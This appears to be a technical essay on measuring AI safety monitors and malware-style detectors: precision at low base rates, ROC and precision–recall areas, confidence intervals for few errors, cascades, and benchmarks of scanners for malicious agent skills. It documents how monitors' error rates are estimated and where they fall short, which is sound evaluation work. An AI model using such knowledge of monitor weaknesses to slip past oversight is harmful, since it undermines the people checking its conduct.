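$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of a positive in real traffic}}{\text{odds of a positive in the test set}}$$

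where the old and new odds are those that a flagged item is positive.

Say a vendor reports 96% precision for a malware scanner on a test set in which one file in five is malicious. The odds that a file in the test set is malicious are 1 to 4, and the odds that a flagged file is malicious are 96 to 4, or 24. If one file in 1,000 is malicious in a customer's traffic, the odds before scanning are 1 to 999, so the odds for a flagged file fall to 24 × (1/999) / (1/4) ≈ 0.096, which is a precision of 8.8%.

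In a simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024), a classifier at one setting had a precision of 87% with nine negatives per positive and 39% with 99. Converting the 87% to 99 negatives per positive gives 38%, close to the simulated 39%.

The formula fails when the published precision is 100%, because the odds are then infinite. In that case, the detector raised no false alarms in the test, so its FPR is unknown.

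Conversions like this are often necessary because of how test sets are built. According to *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), researchers often keep every example of the rare class and discard most of the common one, which makes precision look better than it will be in use. Brabec and colleagues argue against resampling the test set to match the real base rate. They recommend estimating recall and FPR as accurately as the data allow and calculating precision from those. They also suggest plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can find the precision at their own base rate.

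### Two curves for the same detector

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's performance at every threshold. It plots recall on the vertical axis against false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from where the detector flags nothing to where it flags everything. The area under the curve is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither the curve nor its area depends on the base rate.

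The trouble is that the area counts every FPR equally. For a monitor that must keep its FPR below 0.1%, the usable part is a thousandth of the plot's width. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A finds no positives at all until its FPR reaches 1%, and then finds every one. Its area is 0.99.
- Detector B is the example monitor, which finds 90% of positives at an FPR of 0.1%. If it ranks the remaining items no better than chance, its area is 0.95.

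A has the better area and looks almost perfect. But at one positive in 1,000 its precision can't exceed 9%, while B reaches 47%.

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. The area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and many papers report it as "average precision". Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.05 is well below chance on a balanced test set but fifty times the chance level when one item in 1,000 is positive.

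Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, show that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly exaggerate the area under it. Their example has 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and a single measured point, with 2% recall and 100% precision. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031. This error matters for language models that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because a classifier that outputs no score gives only one point on the curve.

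### The dispute over which area to use

Davis and Goadrich argue that ROC curves can overstate a classifier's performance when negatives greatly outnumber positives. A large increase in false positives barely changes the FPR, because its denominator, the number of negatives, is so large, but it lowers precision a lot. They construct two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first has a smaller area under the ROC curve (0.813 against 0.875) but a much larger area under the precision–recall curve (0.514 against 0.038), because it places over half of the positives near the top.

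Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal with real software. They used 111 positives and 13,444 negatives to test programs that search a worm's genome for genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. The program with the best ROC area, 0.886, had a precision–recall area of 0.054. Another program had a lower ROC area, 0.772, but a higher precision–recall area, 0.106. The ROC areas give little indication that both precision–recall areas are low.

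A detector's ROC and precision–recall curves contain the same information for a given test set. Davis and Goadrich prove that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, the same is true of their precision–recall curves, and vice versa. The areas under the curves can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross, which means that each detector is better in some range of thresholds. The rankings then differ because the two areas weight these ranges differently.

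McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, make this exact. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, used as the threshold, let E stand for the average over such positives, and let π be the base rate. Then

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathrm{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{precision–recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{flag rate}(t)}\right]$$

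Apart from the constant (1 − π), the only difference is the division by the flag rate, which is small at high thresholds. Errors near the top of the ranking therefore lower the precision–recall area much more than errors further down. Moving the first positive from second place to first raises the precision at that point from 50% to 100%, while moving the tenth positive from place 1,001 to 1,000 raises it from 0.999% to 1%. Either correction raises the ROC area by the same amount.

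McDermott and colleagues conclude that rare positives alone are no reason to prefer the precision–recall area, which suits cases where false alarms do more harm than misses. They recommend the ROC area where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, or where nobody yet knows how a model will be used.

They also prove that the precision–recall area can favor some groups over others. If positives are rare enough in one group compared with another, and the model's scores are accurate probabilities for that group, the single ranking correction that raises the area most will be in the other group. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled a model's scores slightly and kept the best version. Choosing by precision–recall area worsened the ranking within the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups. The effect was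 milder and less consistent on four real datasets, where the groups' base rates were closer.

Their examples concern groups of people, but a monitor that looks for several harms at once could have the same problem. If requests about cyberattacks are far more common than requests about biological weapons, developers who choose between versions by the area under the precision–recall curve may improve detection of cyberattack requests while worsening detection of biological weapons requests.

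Richardson and colleagues object to the precision–recall area mainly because it depends on the base rate. In their simulations, the same classifier's area changed drastically with the share of positives, and subtracting or dividing by a random guesser's score did not fix this. The size of the effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve, so no single correction works for all classifiers. Two teams that sample the same malware collection at different base rates can therefore publish areas that are not comparable.

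McDermott and colleagues searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call the area under the precision–recall curve better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim. The rest most often cite Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the curve but never say that its area is the better measure. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim and cites Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, is more careful. It uses average precision to choose between models on the same data, warns against comparing its values across datasets, and also reports the ROC area.

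A precision–recall area means little without its base rate, as the critics say, but their defense of the ROC area is weaker for monitors than for cancer screening. Although the ROC area treats all errors equally, most of it comes from FPRs too high for a monitor to be practical, an objection Brabec and colleagues also make. An FPR of 5% may be tolerable in a first stage, and perhaps 0.05% in a final classifier, but recall at an FPR of 50% is irrelevant to both.

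### Measures for the low-FPR region

A more direct approach is to look only at the FPRs that matter, most simply by measuring recall at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. This recall doesn't depend on the base rate, and anyone who knows the base rate can use it to calculate precision. However, the measure is noisy when the test set has only 1,000 negatives, because the few highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

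A partial area averages recall over a range of FPRs, which reduces noise. Richardson and colleagues use the range from 0 to 10%, rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. In their simulation, this partial area distinguished two classifiers with the same area under the full ROC curve, and it did not change with the base rate. But 99% of the range lies above an FPR of 0.1%, so the measure gives very little weight to the region that matters most when positives are rare.

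Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% and take the area under that curve. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. They explain that ordinary ROC area is unreliable as a guide to performance at low FPRs, which decide whether a classifier is fit for production, and that recall at a single FPR is too noisy. Divided by the width of the range, the area is an average recall:

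$$\text{log-scaled area} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \text{recall at FPR } 10^{u}\; du$$

Applied to detectors A and B, the measures disagree completely:

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the whole ROC curve | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Average recall, FPR from 0 to 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average recall, FPR from 0.1% to 10%, log scale | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall at an FPR of 0.1% | 0% | 90% |

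Choosing the range still requires a judgment about the false-positive rates at which a detector will run. The range from 0.1% to 10% fits a first stage well, since Anthropic's probe later escalated 5.5% of live traffic. It fits the final decision less well, because the whole cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges and its FPR on live traffic was therefore at most about 0.05%, below the range. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because a detector with an FPR of 0.1% on test data full of borderline prompts probably has a lower FPR on ordinary traffic.

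### Cost-weighted error

Another way to get a single number is to say how bad each kind of error is and add up the damage. If a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_alarm, then

$$\text{expected cost per item} = \pi\, C_{\text{miss}}\,(1-\text{recall}) + (1-\pi)\, C_{\text{alarm}}\,\text{FPR}$$

Only the ratio of the two weights affects which detector wins:

$$\frac{\text{weight on the miss rate}}{\text{weight on the FPR}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}}$$

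Anyone who adds a miss rate to a false-positive rate (FPR) assumes a value for the odds of a positive multiplied by how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, even if they mention neither. A plain average of the two rates is right only if this product is 1. When one case in 1,000 is positive, the odds are 1 to 999, so a miss would have to be 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues give each miss rate a weight of 5, each FPR on hard negatives a weight of 2, and each FPR on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. They use the weighted average to set thresholds and rank classifiers. Their reasons for these weights are that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, that they can accept an occasional flag on a hard negative, and that "true negatives are very rare", by which they presumably mean positives.

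The weights of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts give a product of 0.1. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 100 of these false alarms at a base rate of one in 1,000, and about 10,000 at one in 100,000. If a false alarm is equally bad on either kind of prompt, the weights of 2 for hard negatives and 50 for ordinary prompts imply that hard negatives make up about 4% of harmless traffic. These figures are rough because the average covers several test sets and includes more sets of attacks than of ordinary prompts.

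An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues raised it to 5 because the old weight seemed to produce few false alarms but extremely high miss rates, and they published both sets of results. The change amounts to assuming that attacks are about five times as common, or that each missed attack is five times as bad. It reordered the methods:

| Classifier | Rank and error, misses weighted 5 | Rank and error, misses weighted 1 |
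|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1st of 16 (2.04%) | 8th of 15 (1.32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2nd (2.21%) | 4th (0.94%) |
| Sliding-window probe with 20 attention heads | 7th (2.74%) | 1st (0.87%) |
| Plain attention probe | 9th (3.53%) | 3rd (0.94%) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has no adjustable threshold, so it made the same errors under both weightings. It fell from first to eighth because the weights changed and because Kramár and colleagues had set its competitors' thresholds to suit each weighting. The uncertainty is wide, so small differences in rank mean little. But with misses weighted 1, the plain attention probe came third despite missing 92% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because it raised almost no false alarms.

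Cost curves, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain, plot a classifier's expected cost against a single quantity that combines the base rate with the cost ratio, so they don't require committing to one set of weights. In one of their examples, a base rate of 9% with costs of 91 per miss and 9 per false alarm falls at the same point as a balanced dataset with equal costs. An operator can find the point that matches its own traffic and costs and see which detector has the lowest expected cost there.

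## What can be inferred from a handful of positives

Suppose a cascade catches 38 of the 40 positives in a test set and flags 2 of the 2,000 negatives. Its measured recall is 95% and its measured FPR is 0.1%, so its estimated precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is 8.7%. One more false alarm in the test would have lowered that estimate to 6.0%, and one fewer would have raised it to 16%. With so few errors, the test results are compatible with a wide range of precisions, which can be calculated using statistical methods.

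### Intervals for a single rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range that a method computes from data, such that the range would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The share of tests in which it really does is the method's coverage. The textbook formula for a rate p̂ measured on n items is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval treats chance errors as following a symmetric bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the observed proportion p̂. Both steps fail when the proportion is near 0 or 1. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval, which wrongly implies that the test proved the detector never raises any.

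A larger sample doesn't necessarily improve the formula's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 items and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because one event in 592 items gives an interval that ends just below 0.5%. About 15% of samples that size contain exactly one event, and from 592 items on, every interval based on one event misses the true rate.

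Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated language-model benchmarks and found coverage of 92.5% with 100 questions. They advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold is too low for detectors, because the simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, while a monitor's FPR is close to 0. At such low rates, the formula's reliability depends on the number of errors in the test, so 2,000 negatives with only two false alarms is still a small sample.

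The Wilson interval repairs the formula by computing the width from the candidate rate instead of the measured one. For each possible true rate p, it asks whether p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is the one that p would produce. The interval consists of every p that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation for x events in n items, with z = 1.96, gives

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

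The interval's center is roughly the rate after adding two events and two non-events to the data. The interval always stays between 0 and 1, and its width remains sensible when x is zero.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It contains every p for which the probability of a count of x or more and the probability of a count of x or fewer are both at least 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95% and is often well above it.

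| | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 38 of 40 | 88.2% to 101.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 83.1% to 99.4% |
| FPR, 2 of 2,000 | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0.027% to 0.364% | 0.012% to 0.361% |

Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" and prefer Wilson for small samples. But they show that Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84% when the expected number of events is around 0.18, and a good detector's expected number of false alarms may well be near that. For a promise such as "the FPR is below 0.4%", Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage seems worth the wider interval.

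Forty positives leave recall fairly well determined, but the miss rate much less so. It could be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

### No false alarms and the rule of three

If the true FPR is p, the chance that n independent negatives produce no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result a 5% chance is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

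This is the rule of three, which gives a one-sided limit. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

Solving for n instead gives the size of test needed to support a claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the formal result and applies it to tests that look for harmful model outputs. No harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, gives an upper limit of 0.57%. The same arithmetic for false alarms, with room for a few of them, gives these requirements:

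| False alarms in the test | Negatives needed to support an FPR below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The cascade with 2 false alarms in 2,000 negatives falls well short of the first column's requirement, although its measured FPR is exactly 0.1%. The smallest test that could succeed is also a poor choice when planning, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, which should pass, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 negatives without a false alarm.

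Published test sets are often smaller. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) measures how well language models recognize hazardous actions by a coding agent, using 252 harmless actions in one set and 60 in another. Even with no false positives, the upper limits on the false-positive rate would be 1.2% and 4.9%.

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average FPRs of 0.04% and 0.01% for a safety monitor on the responses of two language models. Each is an unweighted average over five datasets of harmless questions, such as math problems and programming tasks. In a dataset of 500 items, a single false alarm would add 0.04 percentage points to that average, so the difference between the two models could come from very few items. The report also cautions that some of the supposedly harmless items may be unsafe. At an FPR of 0.01%, one mislabeled item in 10,000 can double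 the measured rate.

If two systems both produce no positives, the results also cannot show which has the lower rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for language models before and after extra training. Two thousand runs of each typically produced no failure, which showed that failures were rare in both but not whether training had made them rarer. Kaur calculates that if a rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, zero events in 520 trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is close to no evidence.

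Testing a cascade can take fewer labelled negatives, because its FPR is f₁ × f₂ and an operator can read f₁ almost directly off the escalation rate. If the first stage escalates 5% of negatives, an FPR below 0.01% requires f₂ to be below 0.2%, and 1,500 escalated negatives without a false alarm are enough to show that. Testing the whole cascade directly would take 30,000 negatives, of which 28,500 would stop at the first stage. Someone still has to sample the escalated negatives from the traffic on which the cascade will run and label them.

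### An interval for precision

Precision depends on both recall and the false-positive rate (FPR), so its interval must combine their uncertainties. A crude method pairs the worst ends of the two Clopper–Pearson intervals to get the lower limit and the best ends to get the upper limit. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a recall of 83.1% with an FPR of 0.361% gives a precision of 2.2%, and 99.4% with 0.012% gives 45%. This range is too wide because it assumes that both estimates are off by as much as their intervals allow, and that both errors make the classifier look better or both make it look worse.

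A proper joint interval starts from the odds that a flagged item is positive. Taking logarithms turns the product of base rate odds and likelihood ratio into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log(\text{recall}) - \log(\text{FPR})$$

The measurements of recall and FPR come from different items, so their errors are independent and the variances add. The delta method, which approximates a curve by its slope at the measured point, supplies the variance of each logarithm. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives in the test,

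$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{1-\text{recall}}{\text{recall}\times n_+} + \frac{1-\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR}\times n_-}$$

Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*, derived this interval for medical tests evaluated on separately collected groups of sick and healthy people, which is also how most detector benchmarks come about. (A journal version followed in 2007.)

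In the example, the recall term is 0.0013 and the FPR term is 0.4995. The standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.708. Multiplying by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of 4.0, so the odds could be anywhere from a quarter of the measured value to four times it. The 95% interval for precision is therefore 2.3% to 27.6%.

The FPR contributes more than 99% of the variance. Its term is close to one divided by the number of false alarms in the test, here 1/2, however many negatives it took to find them. Collecting ten times as many positives would accomplish nothing for precision, while ten times as many negatives would help a great deal:

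| Test results | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|
| 38 of 40 positives, 2 of 2,000 negatives | 2.3% to 27.6% |
| 380 of 400 positives, 2 of 2,000 negatives | 2.3% to 27.5% |
| 38 of 40 positives, 20 of 20,000 negatives | 5.7% to 12.9% |

A team with only a handful of positives can still estimate precision well if it has enough negatives, which are usually easy to get. The shortage of positives limits how well the team can estimate recall.

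Mercaldo and colleagues checked the method with 10,000 simulated test sets for each of many combinations of sample size, recall and FPR. In the results they report, the log-odds interval had an average coverage of 95.4%. An interval computed directly on precision averaged 93.3%, and in one configuration its upper end exceeded 100% in 47% of the simulations. Their lowest base rate was 5%, far above the base rates at which monitors operate, but this matters less than it might seem because a known base rate shifts the log-odds interval without changing its width.

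The formula divides by zero when the test produces no false alarms. With a true FPR of 0.1% and 2,000 negatives, this would happen in about one test in seven. Mercaldo and colleagues suggest adding about 1.9 to every count, and the R function that Schaarschmidt documents in *BDtest* switches to this adjusted interval whenever a count is zero. In the simulations, however, the adjusted log-odds interval had only 92.0% coverage.

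Simulation avoids the division. Bowyer and colleagues recommend starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely. After x events in n items, the plausible values of the rate then follow a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. To get an interval for precision:

1. Draw a recall from the beta distribution with parameters 39 and 3.
2. Draw an FPR from the one with parameters 3 and 1,999.
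3. Calculate the precision at the chosen base rate.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

This gives about 2.5% to 23%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that Brown and colleagues favor, adds a half to each count instead of one and gives about 3% to 31%. The lower ends are close to each other and to the delta method's. The upper end depends on how low the FPR might be, and two false alarms constrain that so weakly that the choice of prior makes a visible difference. With no false alarms in 2,000, adding one to each count would give 5% to 88%, and only the lower end would be worth reporting.

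Gastwirth (1987) derived approximate standard errors for the precision of screening tests in *The Statistical Precision of Medical Screening Procedures*. Gastwirth concluded that tests for rare conditions need confirmatory tests, and that studies of their accuracy need moderately large samples. For an FPR near 0.1%, a moderately large sample means tens of thousands of negatives.

#### When the base rate is uncertain too

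So far we have assumed that the base rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. In practice it also has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate changes the odds that a flag is correct by about the same factor.

Suppose the base rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from an audit that found 2 positives in 20,000 randomly chosen items. The variance of its logarithm is about 1/2, as it was for the two false alarms. Adding this to the earlier 0.5008 gives 1.0007, which increases the factor on the odds from 4.0 to 7.1. The interval for precision is then 1.3% to 40%.

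This calculation covers only the luck of the sample. A base rate borrowed from another service, or from last year, may be wrong by much more than its interval suggests. In that case it is clearer to give a separate interval for each plausible base rate:

| Base rate | Measured precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 19% to 79% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.7% | 2.3% to 27.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% to 3.7% |

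### Near-duplicates in the test set

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. The attacks in a collection rarely are, because many often come from a single prompt or malware author and differ only in details. A detector that catches one of these variants will probably catch the rest.

The design effect measures the loss. If the items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, then

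$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective sample} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Suppose the 40 positives are ten attacks, each worded four ways, and results for versions of the same attack have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 2.5, so the 40 items carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The Wilson interval for recall widens from 83.5%–98.6% to 73%–99%.

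*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on benchmarks with Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage, the standard error that allowed for grouping was 3.05 times the naive one. This is a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions give roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from the data, and grouping the items requires knowing where each one came from.

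*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which presents a protocol for automated AI evaluation, shows how much the choice of unit matters. Its control test produced no false detections, which puts the upper limit on the false-detection rate at 13.9% if the units are the 20 separate components, or 5.4% if they are the 54 combinations of component and test condition. The study bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the lower figure as descriptive, which is the careful choice if results from the same component tend to agree.

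The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. A program draws ten attacks at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, takes all four versions of each, and recalculates recall. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples this way, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together.

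With as few as ten groups, though, the remedy can fail. If both misses in the example are versions of the same attack, resampling gives an interval of 85% to 100%, which is narrower than the one that ignored the grouping. We can't infer from ten attacks how the cascade would perform on a different one. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard errors Miller recommends have the same weakness, giving intervals that were too narrow on small simulated benchmarks with grouped questions. Only a model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage, and the test data were simulated from that same model.

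### Choosing on the test data

A measured rate is also too optimistic if the team used the same data to make choices, such as where to set the threshold. If the team sets the threshold at the third-highest score among the 2,000 negatives, two negatives lie above it and the measured FPR is 0.1%. A new negative from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 2,001, so its chance of landing in the top three, and therefore above the threshold, is 3 in 2,001. The true FPR is thus about 0.15% on average, 50% higher than the measured one.

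The same reasoning applies to a threshold set just below the lowest-scoring positive. With 40 positives, measured recall is 100%, but a new positive has a 1 in 41 chance of scoring below all of them, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 7%. The threshold for Hou and Yang's skill scanner was set on 55 positives, so the limit is 5% if new malicious items resemble the old ones.

Choosing a single threshold on the test data introduces limited bias. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their individual probes on separate validation data, but obtained their cascade results by sweeping thresholds and plotting the test results. They consider this unproblematic because they varied only one parameter, and the bias is probably small. But the advantage of the best cascade settings is also small compared with their error bars, most of which overlap, so even a slight bias could affect the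 ranking.

Choosing among many candidates distorts the recall estimate more. If 20 prompts for the same classifier all have a true recall of 90%, each has a 22% chance of catching 38 or more of 40 positives. If their errors are independent, at least one will do so 99% of the time, and a team that reported only the best result would then report a measured recall of at least 95%. Prompts tested on the same items tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

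Kramár and colleagues provide a rare example of this effect in real detectors. They trained each type of probe 100 times with different random seeds, chose the version with the lowest error on the validation data, and reported its error on the test data. For one type, the chosen version had a weighted test error of 3.5%, only slightly better than the median version's 3.8%. The version that did best on the test data had an error of 1.8%, so reporting that one would have made the error look about half as large. They suggest that better validation data might help select a version closer to this best one. Some of the gap must also come from luck on the test set, and measuring how much would require a third dataset.

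The same problem arose when AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs. Much of the early improvement on the validation data seems to have come from lucky random seeds, and the gains were smaller on the test data.

The error bars for probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds, while those for language models show the chance error from a finite test set. Neither includes both sources of variation, so readers can't directly compare the bars in the same chart.

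Reusing a test set causes the same problem more gradually. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* reports that a follow-up comparison, designed after earlier results were known, used a confirmation set for the second time. Each such round lets knowledge of the test items influence the next design, and no interval formula corrects for this influence.

### Comparing a cascade with its final classifier

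To measure how many positives a first stage loses, a team should run the cascade and the final classifier alone on the same items. For example, suppose the final classifier alone catches 380 of 400 positives and the cascade catches 376, a difference of one percentage point. If these results came from two separate sets of 400 positives, the interval for the difference would run from −2.2 to 4.2 points, too wide to show whether the first stage did any harm.

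The comparison is much more precise when both systems are run on the same items. If the first stage only discards or escalates, the cascade's alarms are a subset of the final classifier's, so the two systems differ on only 4 positives, which the final classifier catches and the first stage discards. The loss in recall is 4 of 400, with a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.3% to 2.5%. The 376 positives that both systems catch and the 20 that both miss no longer add noise to the estimate.

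Cascades that flag high scores outright, or that add the two stages' scores, can also catch positives that the final classifier misses. If b positives are lost and c are gained, out of n, then

$$\text{net loss} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

This is Miller's formula for paired comparisons, applied to yes-or-no outcomes. When only a few outcomes change in either direction, it has the same faults as the textbook interval, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend simulation instead. If the positives include near-duplicates, the resampling should keep each group of near-duplicates together and keep the pairs intact. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* does this by using the same resampled families of items for both conditions.

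An interval that includes zero does not show that the first stage is harmless, since a small enough test will always produce one. The team has to decide in advance how much loss it would accept, then check whether the upper limit is below that margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a cascade with 4 losses in 400 narrowly fails, because the one-sided upper limit is 2.3%. With 3 losses, the limit would be 1.9% and the cascade would pass. If the team chose its margin after seeing the 4 losses, it could easily justify 2.5 points and pass the cascade.

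The rule of three gives the minimum size of such a test. A margin of 1 point needs about 300 positives if the first stage loses none of them, 475 if it loses one and 630 if it loses two. With the original 40 positives, even a result of no losses would leave an upper limit of 7% on the loss rate. Having few positives is most limiting here, and adding negatives doesn't help.

If the final classifier is a language model, its answer may vary from run to run. Scoring every item once and then applying the first stage's decision to the stored scores keeps this variation out of the comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model as a check, since any difference between them must be noise. The equivalent check for a cascade would be to run the final classifier twice, without the first stage, and count the positives whose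 classification changes.

The same items can also be used to estimate the share of the final classifier's false alarms that the first stage removes, which determines whether precision rises. Estimating this share takes far more negatives than measuring the loss of recall might suggest. If the final classifier alone raises two false alarms in the test and the first stage removes one of them, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

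## Benchmarks of malicious agent skills

In 2026, several research teams published tests of scanners for malicious agent skills. Hou and Yang tested their cascade, SkillSieve, on 390 skills whose labels people had checked. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested a two-stage scanner on 1,650 files in *SkillGate*. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues had a language model write most of their malicious skills and ran each of those in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that it worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues built *Malicious SkillBench* by merging existing collections and removing duplicates. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues drew a small test set from public sources for *The Devil Wears Markdown*.

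| Test set | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious | Where the malicious skills come from | Where the harmless skills come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSieve | 55 | 335 | 14% | Known attacks, mostly on the ClawHub registry | ClawHub, selection not explained |
| SkillGate | 150 | 1,500 | 9.1% | Hand-written attacks inserted into real skills | Public repositories |
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 50% | 3,214 generated, 703 found in public registries, 27 from scanners' own test suites | The most downloaded skills on ClawHub |
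| Malicious SkillBench | 7,505 | 2,235 | 77% | Eleven earlier collections | Five earlier collections |
| The Devil Wears Markdown | 80 | 60 | 57% | MalSkillBench and the security firm Datadog | MalSkillBench and a curated list |

### Earlier warnings from malware research

Android malware researchers had already faced the same problem. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) re-ran published classifiers on about 129,000 apps. About 10% of the apps were malicious, to match their estimate of the real share. When they raised the share of malware in the test set, precision rose and recall hardly changed, as expected from the formula for precision. They also found that many studies had trained classifiers on apps newer than the test apps. With a realistic share of malware and the apps in date order, the classifiers did much worse than in their published results.

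Arp, Quiring and colleagues (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including the base-rate fallacy, and found at least three in every paper.

In one widely used collection of Android apps, much of the malware came from Chinese app stores and most of the harmless apps came from Google Play, so a classifier could score well by recognizing the store. When some experiments were repeated with both kinds of app taken from Google Play, the recall of two classifiers fell by more than ten percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

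### How common malicious skills are

Predicting a scanner's performance on a real registry from its test results requires the registry's base rate of malicious skills, and published figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, report the lowest in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) published the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review in *ClawHub Security Signals*. They also repeat the security firm Koi's count, which Hou and Yang cite. MalSkillBench repeats a count by another security firm, Snyk. Yang and colleagues repeat the highest figure, which they attribute to security researchers.

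| Count | Date (2026) | Registry | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Koi | February | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 12% |
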